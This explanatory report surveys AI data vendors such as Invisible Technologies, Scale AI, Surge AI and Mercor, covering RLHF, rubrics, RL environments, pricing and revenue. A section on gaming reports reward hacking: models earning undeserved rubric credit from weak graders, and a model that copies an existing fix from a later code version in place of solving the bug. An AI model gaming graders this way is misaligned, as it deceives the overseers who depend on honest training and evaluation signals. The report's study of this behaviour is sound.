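# Invisible Technologies among AI data vendors: Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and others

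## What AI data vendors sell, and why the work moved to experts

Invisible Technologies is a data vendor. It sells human judgement to AI labs, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models. Labs train their models to give answers like those that hired people write, pick or mark as correct, so the models' behaviour reflects those people's knowledge, taste and mistakes.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are AI labs in this sense. Invisible's rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake and Turing. Most of the workers are contractors who earn by the hour or by the task and are not employed by the vendor or the lab. Their job has changed a good deal since they drew boxes around cars in images, though the older kinds of work still exist.

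### Labels and example answers

The oldest product is data labeling, also called annotation, which means attaching a category, mark or score to an item. For example, a lab sends photographs with instructions, a worker outlines every car, and the vendor returns a file of outlines and tags. For text, the lab sends a chatbot's answers, and the worker might rate each one from 1 to 7 and tick a box if it makes up facts or gives harmful advice.

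A chatbot also needs example answers to imitate. The lab sends prompts (the questions or instructions a user might type), and workers write the answers a good assistant would give. The lab then trains the model to produce similar answers. Writing them is slow, however, and each example shows the model one good response without showing how much worse another would be.

### Rankings and the reward model

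Comparing answers is quicker than writing them. The lab sends a prompt with several answers from its own model, and the worker ranks them. Labs use these rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

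OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. A screening test measured how sensitive candidates were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted potentially harmful text. Its stated aims did not include assessing professional knowledge. OpenAI used example answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of answers to about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so a single ranking could provide up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

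No lab can ask a person about every answer a model produces in training. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the person would have chosen. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The formula that ties this number to human choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.5. If A leads by one point, the chance is 0.73, and if it leads by three, 0.95. With a one-point lead for A, the penalty in training is −log(0.73), or 0.31, if the contractor chose A. If the contractor chose B, the penalty is −log(0.27), or 1.31, and training pushes r(B) up and r(A) down. Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues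 set it so that the contractors' own example answers had an average reward of zero.

The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to score higher. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the version trained on example answers, because too much training for higher scores leads it to exploit the reward model's errors.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The model had been trained on the preferences of similar contractors, but a separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the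 preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than human values in general.

### Why general raters stopped being enough

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals now work through its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), an October 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The bigger change is in what they check. A sample instruction in the InstructGPT paper asks for a story about a wise frog, and anyone who reads well can say which of two frog stories is better. By contrast, *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (InvestmentNews, 2026) describes a Mercor advertisement seeking experienced financial advisers to audit how an AI model builds a portfolio, judges a client's appetite for risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. Someone who has never done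 this work can see that a retirement plan is fluent and well laid out, but may well miss that the money runs out.

Rankings from such a person teach the model to write fluent, well-laid-out answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that reward models built on preferences tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and the raters' own biases. 凤凰网 reports a similar worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to use. Neither source measures how often lay raters miss what an expert would catch, so the size of the problem is a matter of judgement.

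The work also moved to experts because some professional work can't be tested automatically. Code can be, by checking whether it compiles and prints the right output, so a model can attempt a programming task thousands of times and learn from each result without human review. Mathematics problems with known answers work the same way. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so labs have paid professionals billions of dollars in total, according to 凤凰网, to write down what good work in their field consists of.

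Invisible Technologies argues in its marketing that a lab's engineers can build practice material for coding and mathematics, but that no lab can hire experts in fund accounting, insurance and hospital administration all at once. Invisible sells access to such experts, so the argument suits it. Some people in the industry instead see a shortage of expert work that has been checked. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at labs and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026. They quote a founder who finds experts easily enough but struggles to manage them and check their work. Others wondered how to stop contractors from secretly using a chatbot to do the job.

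Generalists still do some of this work. On November 30, 2026, the science journalist John Horgan published a recruiting email for Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* The network's members write prompts and reference answers and grade a model's general reasoning.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written by an expert, that a person or an AI model uses to score an answer. The lab asks for material in a given field. The expert writes a realistic prompt, an ideal answer and the criteria that make it ideal, and a reviewer checks the work before it goes back to the lab. An AI model can then apply the rubric to any number of answers without the expert. 凤凰网 describes the experience of a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, on a Mercor project where several hundred people were doing this work. Each task took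 hours, and nobody told her which lab it was for.

The score is points earned divided by points available. In an invented example, a user writes that her father is 71, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has a sore knee, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. The model replies that he shouldn't, because ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. It adds that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller and that she should ask his pharmacist before he takes anything new. The weights below follow the scale in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which gives 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

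| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 5 | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol and warns that regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | 0 |
| Tells the user to consult a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 3 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The answer scores 8/12, or 0.67. It gets no points for the paracetamol criterion because it includes the suggestion but not the warning. A careless grader might award the 3 points anyway and report 11/12, or 0.92. This is why Tkachenko and colleagues want each criterion to test only one thing, and would split this one in two.

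The best-known public set of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are used across many.

HealthBench was created to test models, and Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI asked whether rubrics could also be used to train them. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, a stronger AI model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The small model then produced 16 answers to each prompt, a grader model scored them, and training shifted the small model towards the answers that scored above the average for that prompt. A comparison model was trained the same way, except that the grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. On HealthBench,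 the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher than the comparison model in relative terms. A parallel run on science prompts gained up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up points. Fixed weights were easier to interpret but brittle.

A smaller trial in the same paper tests the value of experts more directly. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The score was 34.8% after training with physicians' own rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics from an AI model that had seen a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics from an AI model that had not, and 23.9% with a plain mark from 1 to 10. The gap between the first two scores is too small to read much into. But a good reference answer, which Gunjal and colleagues treat as a stand-in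 for expert guidance, helped training about as much as a physician's handwritten rubric did, a result unfavorable to vendors that sell handwritten rubrics, including Scale AI.

### RL environments

A rubric of this kind is for grading written answers. But much office work is a series of actions in software. For that work, labs buy reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model attempts tasks and is scored automatically.

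The lab says what kind of work it wants the model to learn. Engineers build a copy of the software used for that work, such as a spreadsheet program or a website like Airbnb, and a person who knows the job writes the tasks and defines what a finished one looks like. The lab receives a package it can run on its own machines, containing the simulated software, the actions the model can take (clicking, typing, running code), the tasks, and a grader for each task. Some graders compare the model's answer with a known correct one, such as the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates or a reference table of revenue by region. When that kind of check isn't enough, the grader is often an AI model with a rubric.

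Most of Barber and Denain's contacts put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. In an undated report, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and says OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent.

Tasks have to be hard but not hopeless, and the reason is arithmetic. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt counts for

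(its score − the group's average score) / the spread of scores in the group.

If every attempt at a task passes, or every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. When a model passes a task 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight have the same result is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. Barber and Denain's contacts wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no model ever passes may be impossible, and finding out takes more expert hours because a second person has to solve it without seeing the answer.

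Rubrics can distinguish a response that scores 0.67 from one that scores 0.58, where a pass/fail test would record two failures. They can also help where a test already exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that checking the final answer to a mathematics problem misses bad reasoning in the steps leading to it.

### Disagreement, gaming and cheaper substitutes

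Experts often disagree about whether an answer is good, even though all of this work relies on their ability to tell. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. Usually two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This is worse than it sounds because physicians passed 77% of what they saw, and two people passing answers at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is roughly 0.36 here.

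Differences in how strictly individual physicians mark explain little of this. The physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and 82% is explained by neither the physician nor the criterion, so hiring better physicians would not help much. Writing better cases might help a little. The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when a conversation left out information a doctor would need, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds.

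Experts seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians from leading Chinese hospitals marked which steps in a chain of medical reasoning contained errors, and two independent readings of 1,000 cases gave a kappa of 0.69. But both readers started from the same suggested marks, which raises agreement whenever both accept a suggestion without scrutiny.

Models also learn to game rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI paper, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science rubrics and had three stronger AI models re-mark the answers. When a weak grader scored the answers during training, more of the credit was undeserved as training went on. Early in the medical run, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria for which the small model had newly gained credit, and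 by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error, as in the paracetamol example, was giving credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

A better grader does not fix a bad rubric, though. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same kind of judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria caused this, since 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 8.6% penalised errors or clutter. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go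 wrong. An automated pipeline produced the rubrics, and the judges were AI models, so the numbers may not carry over to expert work. However, the physicians' criteria in HealthBench also favour rewarding content over penalising faults, by 76% to 23%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training as one remedy.

RL environments have the same weakness. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they cared most about resistance to cheating. In one known trick, a model asked to fix a bug looks up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

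AI now does more of the grading and some of the rubric writing. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another, so a lab has little reason to pay physicians for routine grading there. Rubric writing is harder to automate. Tkachenko and colleagues, at the vendor Handshake, built a system in which GPT-5.1 drafts a rubric, tests it on sample answers and revises it. They then ranked eight models' answers by the AI rubric and by an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.428, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That was the best of the methods they tried, and they still advise that experts review every rubric. Handshake has an interest in this result because it sells experts' work, and stronger models than GPT-5.1 have since come out, but a correlation of 0.428 is far too low for the system to replace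 experts.

Closing the gap may not take many expert hours. At the fund manager Vanguard, Bansal and colleagues had experts grade and explain about 100 examples of rewritten search queries, turned the explanations into a four-part rubric, and had an AI model do the rest of the grading. Their search system found the right documents up to 6% more often than one trained on pass/fail scores, although the test used general-knowledge questions rather than Vanguard's own documents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that needs no new expert work. It learns criteria by comparing a model's drafts with writing that experts have already published, and it brought large gains on academic papers, fiction and Wikipedia articles, which all have many good public examples. Examples of fund accounting and hospital paperwork are mostly private, so for those a lab still has to find someone who does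 the job.

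## How Invisible Technologies recruits, checks and charges

Francis Pedraza founded Invisible in 2015 as a virtual-assistant service for executives, who emailed their chores to a special address. *Invisible*, a profile by Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, describes how a request to set up a meeting went to several people at once. One found a free slot in the calendar, another wrote the briefing document, and software did the repetitive parts. Executives had to spend at least $2,000 a month.

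The business then moved towards companies with a lot of routine work. In 2020, when lockdowns had disrupted the usual outsourcing firms, Invisible did data entry on restaurant menus for the delivery company DoorDash. Its revenue was still only $3.75 million in 2021, according to Asplund's *Invisible at $134M in revenue*, another Sacra report.

OpenAI contacted Invisible in the spring of 2022, before releasing ChatGPT. In Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024), Invisible's founder, Pedraza, recalled that an early version of the chatbot made things up and that OpenAI wanted a partner for RLHF to fix this. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters, so this account is his alone. Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023) gives stronger evidence of the work itself, citing internal messages and a recorded staff meeting that showed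 hundreds of Invisible's contractors were training OpenAI's models by early 2023.

Invisible had let 31 of these contractors go by March 16, 2023. At the meeting, Kamron Palizban, its vice president of operations, told staff that OpenAI wanted fewer of them. Many had worked on projects that brought OpenAI too little return. Managers chose whom to drop partly by "quality" and "throughput", and offered many of them a place on another OpenAI team. This appears to be the only round of layoffs at Invisible that the press has reported. The work later grew again. Pedraza told Reuters that by September 2024 more than 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI alone.

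### Named customers and the 80% claim

Cohere, a Canadian lab that builds models for businesses, is Invisible's best-documented customer. It confirmed the relationship to Reuters, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said he had used Invisible's trainers himself to teach a model to find relevant information in a large data set. AI21, an Israeli lab, also confirmed that it was a client. Invisible consistently names Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as customers, but Microsoft did not confirm this. Asplund's *Invisible vs Mercor* also lists Mistral and Perplexity, but does not give Sacra's source.

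Microsoft and AWS both train AI models and buy ordinary business services, so their logos on Invisible's site do not show which kind of work they paid Invisible for. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Invisible Technologies listed Microsoft both as an enterprise that uses its software and as a model provider whose models it has trained.

The company also claims to have served over 80% of the leading AI companies, but its wording keeps changing. In January 2025, it described itself as "trusted by 80% of the world's leading AI model providers". On a later sales page, *We train the world's leading AI models*, the figure is over 80% of leading foundation models. Counting models is different from counting companies, because one lab can release dozens of models. Invisible has published no list of the companies or models it counted, and a single small job years ago might be enough to qualify.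 The customers it names as examples don't include OpenAI, its best-documented large customer. Confidentiality could explain the omission, but it also means that outsiders can't check the percentage or tell how many of these labs still buy from Invisible.

### One job, from order to delivery

In one of Pedraza's examples, OpenAI wants its chatbot to get better at Swedish history. OpenAI's researchers design the experiment, and Invisible recruits and manages people with the right degrees so that OpenAI does not have to manage hundreds of trainers itself. A person familiar with the process told Reuters that dozens of such experiments run at any time, some on OpenAI's tools and some on the vendors'.

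Invisible now finds contractors through its marketplace, Meridial. According to Meridial's *What to expect*, applicants list their skills, languages and hours, then pass an identity check and, for some projects, a test of their knowledge of the field. If a project fits, Meridial sends an invitation, and the contractor sees the pay and expected length before signing a statement of work. Asplund reported in 2025 that Invisible accepted only about 6% of applicants, and according to Meridial's *Help center*, joining does not guarantee work.

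Software then splits the job into small tasks and assigns them. A contractor who worked on OpenAI's models in 2023 told Business Insider what he did during a shift. He picked a task from his team's list, such as holding a conversation on a random topic with the model's web browsing switched off. He typed a question, and the model produced four answers. For each answer, he chose the types of error from a menu (factual mistakes, spelling, grammar, harassment) and gave a mark from one to seven, where seven meant "basically perfect". Finally, he wrote the answer the model should have given.

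Finished tasks went to both OpenAI and quality checkers at Invisible. The number of tasks the checkers read and the share they sent back are not public. Invisible set a "bar for certification" for new contractors, and some of the contractors it let go in March 2023 had failed to reach it.

*Launching a leading LLM 6 months faster*, an Invisible sales case study, describes an AI developer whose earlier contractors had missed their targets for both volume and accuracy, and whose researchers were overloaded with manual work. Invisible hired and trained a team that handled over 5,000 tasks a day. The six months in the title are Invisible's own estimate of the time it saved, which can't be checked because the case study doesn't name the customer.

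Contractors write the tasks and rubrics for an RL environment and annotate records of what a model did at each step, according to Invisible Technologies' *Expert-built RL environments*. Meridial also recruits people to check whether an AI grader's marks can be trusted and to look for unusual cases that the environment's designers missed.

### Meridial and WeCP

Meridial is the current name for what Invisible called its "Expert Marketplace" in September 2025. It advertises more than 700 projects in a dozen fields, from surgery to screenwriting. In *Work at the frontier. On your terms*, it promises to pay contractors for every minute on a project, without mentioning time spent on tests beforehand. Contractors need a camera only to confirm their identity, not while they work, so Invisible would need another way to catch people who secretly use a chatbot to do the job.

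It is hard to say how many experts Invisible has. Pedraza put the number at 5,000 in September 2024. In June 2026 the company's home page advertised more than 24,000 "vetted experts", and by September its sales page for labs offered a network of more than 22 million. The network figure is over 900 times the home page figure, so the two can't be measures of the same thing. The larger one is probably the number of people Invisible could contact, rather than the number it has tested.

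On March 10, 2026, Invisible Technologies announced an agreement to buy WeCP, whose tests employers use to screen job candidates. WeCP's customers have included Deutsche Telekom and the engine maker Cummins. It has more than 18,000 assessments, each for a particular role or field, and records of two million technical interviews. If a lab suddenly wants 50 actuaries, Invisible could check applicants' expertise with a ready-made test instead of paying an actuary to write one.

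WeCP also has tools for building RL environments and simulated tasks, which have a lot in common with its job tests. A test that gives a candidate a spreadsheet task and scores the result would need only modest changes to score a model instead.

It is less clear how much the data will improve. A hiring test can establish that someone knows accounting, but not that they can write a good rubric. The disagreements among HealthBench's physicians suggest that stricter selection among qualified people may improve the data little. WeCP should help most by keeping out unqualified people, but Invisible has published no results on whether it has.

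### What is left of an hourly rate

Invisible doesn't publish its prices. In Asplund's comparison of Invisible with Mercor, Sacra estimates that labs paid $30 to $45 for an hour of rating and raters received $15 to $20. The share of the price left for Invisible is (price − pay) / price.

| Case | Lab pays per hour | Rater receives | Left for Invisible | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, highest pay | $30.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 | 33% |
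| Midpoints | $37.50 | $17.50 | $20.00 | 53% |
| Highest price, lowest pay | $45.00 | $15.00 | $30.00 | 67% |

Meridial tells contractors that it takes "no platform cut", which is true in that nobody deducts a fee from the advertised rate. But on the midpoint estimate, contractors receive less than half of what the lab pays.

Invisible has to pay for quality checkers, recruitment, software, engineers and sales staff out of that half. Sacra estimates that the company's 2024 profit before depreciation, interest and tax was about $15 million on revenue of $134 million, or 11%. If the midpoint share of 53% had applied to all of that revenue, about $71 million would have been left after contractors' pay, and about $56 million of that would have gone on other costs. This is only a rough guide, since some of the revenue came from outsourcing work with different prices, but it shows that a wide hourly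 margin can still leave a modest profit.

The hourly price is also partly a simplification. According to Sacra, clients usually pay for results, such as a set rate per 1,000 annotations, while Meridial's contractors are paid by the hour. Invisible therefore bears the risk of slow work. In a hypothetical case, a lab pays $12.50 per task and a contractor earning $17.50 an hour finishes three tasks an hour. Invisible keeps $20 of $37.50, as in the table. If confusing instructions slow the contractor to two tasks an hour, Invisible keeps $7.50 of $25, and its share drops from 53% to 30%.

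Sacra also estimates pay in emerging markets at about $5 to $10 an hour, which conflicts with its own range of $15 to $20 unless the two ranges describe different groups of workers. If Invisible paid $7.50 an hour and charged the same midpoint price, it would keep 80% of the price.

These rates mostly describe workers other than experts. Asplund's comparison is undated, but its revenue figures run to the end of 2024, when the shift to experts was well under way. Zhang told Reuters in September 2024 that Cohere could get by with undergraduates a year earlier, but now had physicians and financial analysts. Invisible was then paying experts up to $40 an hour, which would have left it only $5 of Sacra's highest price, so the estimate can't have covered the best-paid work even then.

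It still looks about right for generalists. In 2026, Meridial's *College students & recent grads* offered $15 to $20 an hour for judging search results, and another Meridial listing offered $20 for entry-level work, with no benefits and on the contractor's own computer. Specialists earn more. PitchMeAI's *Training and Development Specialist, AI Trainer*, a repost of a Meridial advertisement, gives a salary of $124,800, or $60 an hour for full-time work, but reposting sites are not very reliable on pay, so this is weak evidence at best.

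We don't know what Invisible charges for an expert it pays $60 an hour. To keep the same 53%, it would have to bill the lab about $129 an hour. If it added the same $20 as for a generalist, it would bill $80 and keep 25%. At that price, the move to experts would raise revenue much faster than profit.

### Revenue and the 2025 funding round

Sacra estimates that Invisible's revenue was $60 million in 2023. Invisible reported $134 million for 2024 and said this was more than double the year before, which puts 2023 below $67 million, consistent with Sacra's estimate. (Asplund in one place calls the $134 million an annualized figure for the end of 2024, but the company presents it as the year's revenue.) Revenue in 2024 was about 36 times the $3.75 million of 2021, and nearly all of that growth came after OpenAI's call.

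No revenue figure for 2025 or 2026 is public. In July 2026 the World Economic Forum's company profile, *Invisible Technologies*, still gave the 2024 figure of $134 million. Labs add and drop vendors quickly, so that figure, now almost two years old, is a poor guide to the company's present size.

Invisible grew without much outside money. Pedraza told Reuters in 2024 that it had been profitable since 2021, had raised only $8 million by selling new shares, and was 70% owned by its team. He valued it at $500 million based on the price of existing shares sold, a figure Reuters could not confirm. In September 2025 the company raised $100 million in a round led by Vanara Capital, a new investment firm founded by former employees of the private equity group TPG. The company did not announce a valuation, but SiliconANGLE's *AI data provider Invisible raises $100M at $2B+ valuation* (2025) cites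 Bloomberg for a figure of more than $2 billion. That is about 15 times 2024 revenue, while the earlier $500 million was about 8 times Sacra's estimate of 2023 revenue.

### The enterprise business

Matthew Fitzpatrick succeeded Benjamin Plummer as chief executive in January 2025. He previously ran QuantumBlack Labs, the AI software arm of the consultancy McKinsey, where he oversaw 1,000 engineers and product leaders. Under him, Invisible has marketed itself to ordinary companies that want to use AI but struggle to get it working.

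In Invisible's software for companies, Neuron gathers and cleans scattered data, Atomic maps how work gets done, Axon runs AI agents that do some of the work, and Synapse tests whether the results are good enough. Meridial supplies people for whatever the software can't handle. The luggage brand Swiss Gear used Invisible to organize its data and forecast demand. The Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team, used Invisible's computer vision models to check their analysis before the 2025 draft, and the team's head of basketball analysis vouches for the result. Other claims come only from Invisible, such as that it saved the stock exchange operator Nasdaq 10,000 developer hours.

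In May 2025 Asplund interpreted all this as Invisible "strategically pivoting away" from AI labs towards banks and insurers. He said the labs were increasingly making training data with AI. The company says its work for labs and its work for enterprises help each other. In *Invisible Technologies raises $100M to make AI work in the enterprise* (Fitzpatrick, 2025), the chief executive promised to keep advancing the labs' models "while translating that progress for enterprise", and Pedraza said enterprises would need the tools Invisible had built for labs.

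Asplund had good reasons at the time. When Invisible announced its funding four months later, it called itself "the AI software platform for the enterprise", said the money would go into that platform, and listed new executives for enterprise accounts and the public sector. In July 2026 it was advertising to eight industries, including banking, insurance and sports.

The prediction that Invisible would leave the labs has not come true. It would hardly have bought WeCP if it were giving up lab work. Meridial's *Invisible Technologies acquires WeCP* states that the founders' work "strengthens Invisible's AI Training business", and neither announcement presents the deal as a way to win enterprise customers. Invisible has also started to sell RL environments and ready-made data sets to labs. Invisible Technologies' *Why frontier labs outsource RL environments* tells lab buyers that the company's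 lasting advantage is its expert network, since anyone can now get the basic software for free. By December 2026, the leadership listed in Invisible Technologies' *Artificial intelligence. Real outcomes* included a head of "RL Data Lab" as well as two sales chiefs for enterprises.

The company's claim that its two businesses support each other is only partly true. Meridial and Synapse clearly serve both kinds of customer, because a bank testing a chatbot and a lab training one both need experts to say what a good answer is. It is less clear what a lab gains from Neuron or Atomic, or what Invisible learned from ranking chatbot answers that applies to luggage sales. The two businesses also need different staff. A contractor can write a rubric from home in an afternoon, while Invisible offers enterprise customers engineers who go into the company to learn how its work is actually done.

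Neither side's share of revenue is public, and the staff numbers are little help in estimating it. Invisible reported a team of 350 in September 2025, but its site gave "250+" in December 2026. The company may have shrunk, or the page may be out of date.

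## How rival vendors find experts and make money

Most of Invisible's rivals report far more revenue than its $134 million. These figures overstate the gap, because the rivals pass much of the money on to contractors and several of the figures are a single good month's revenue multiplied by twelve. How much a vendor keeps depends largely on how it finds experts and whether it sells anything besides their time.

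### Large contractor pools: Scale AI and Surge AI

Scale AI recruits contractors through its own websites and gives them tasks there. Two of these sites are Remotasks, for images, and Outlier, for chatbot work, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. Sacra's *Mercor* puts the pool at about 300,000 contractors. Scale's revenue was $870 million in 2024, when its customers included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. All three left after Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

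Such a pool is appealing partly because its labor is cheap. SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, cites a 2025 investigation in which Scale workers in the Philippines, who were labeling data for Google's self-driving cars, said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave.

Surge AI has an even larger pool of workers but charges much more. Edwin Chen, who had struggled to get good labels at Google, Facebook and Twitter, started it in 2020 with his own savings. It hires through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation, whose website never mentions Surge. Contrary Research counts more than a million workers in 50 countries. Applicants take tests that imitate the job, and those hired get hidden quizzes as they work. In August 2026 DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law,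 medicine and finance.

Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. To show why labels from cheaper workers can cost more in the end, it rechecked GoEmotions, a Google data set of Reddit comments sorted by emotion, in 2022 and found 30% of the labels badly wrong. Surge stood to gain from finding errors, but it is hard to dispute that raters in India were wrong to label a sarcastic comment about cold McDonald's food as love.

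Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes most of Surge's growth to about a dozen labs. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. If Google's spending reached that level in 2024, the two customers supplied about a fifth of Surge's $1.2 billion revenue that year.

Surge has published no revenue figure since then. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, but the site is little known and no other source gives this figure. If it is right, Surge grew by only 17% that year, while Sacra estimates that Mercor's run rate rose from $35 million to $760 million. Surge now markets RL environments as its biggest product. Contrary Research doubts that Surge's lead in labeling will help it much with environments, because they are mostly software.

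### Mercor

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiter. Its three founders, then students, matched Indian engineers with American start-ups over WhatsApp. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and Contrary Research reports that Mercor kept roughly 30%.

In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. According to Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?*, the engineers complained of missed pay, and Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody decided to bypass Scale AI and work directly with its customers.

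Mercor still works much like a recruiter. Its AI software reads applicants' résumés and public code and gives them a 20-minute video interview that covers their experience and a case study. Mercor can recruit more than 5,000 people for a single project. Sacra thinks its main value to labs is access to former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms. Those firms are unlikely to share their methods with a lab that might automate their business, but former employees can describe how the job is done.

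The best evidence on Mercor's finances comes from documents that The Information saw in July 2026. They show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from AI labs. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

Some accounts misreported the growth rate. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), says Mercor's revenue rose 70% year on year and also passed the total for 2025. The original says it was "up 70% from all of last year", which puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million. If the 70% were year on year, Mercor would have taken in $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone, an average annual run rate of $722 million, but the run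 rate it announced that September was only $500 million.

According to the same summary, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so the $614 million in revenue left it with roughly $200 million for staff, computing and everything else.

Mercor expects a margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, direct costs would fall from 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44, a cut of about a third. Mercor could pay experts less to reach that margin, but they could leave for a rival. It is more likely to sell more products that don't require additional expert time for each sale.

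That helps explain why Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up, in July 2026. Deeptune's team had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in. Mercor can use the same copy of an accounting program for many tasks and customers, while it can sell an expert's hour only once. But Mercor's chief executive had invested his own money in Deeptune, so he had an interest on both sides of the sale (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

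Mercor also wants to depend less on the labs. The Information notes that Mercor's business would be at risk if OpenAI or Anthropic switched to a rival. Mercor's fundraising material names the bank Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp as customers, and forecasts that labs will supply less than a third of revenue by 2030. That forecast is ambitious. Other customers made up 9% of revenue, and they would have to spend about 20 times as much as they do now to meet it, even if the labs' spending stayed at its early 2026 level.

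On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce. The round valued the company at $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Part of the money went to employees selling their shares. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed how much, so its new capital could be well below $750 million.

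The announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), refers to "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. That can't be right as written, because Sacra counts only a little over 100,000 contractors hired to date. Five million is probably the number of people the company could contact, like Invisible's 22 million.

### Handshake and micro1

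Handshake had its network before it had any AI business. It started in 2014 as a job site for students and has partnerships with about 1,500 universities. In a 2025 interview with its chief executive, Garrett Lord, Lenny's Newsletter put the network at 500,000 people with PhDs and 3 million with advanced degrees. Handshake already had their email addresses, so it didn't have to find such people as Mercor did.

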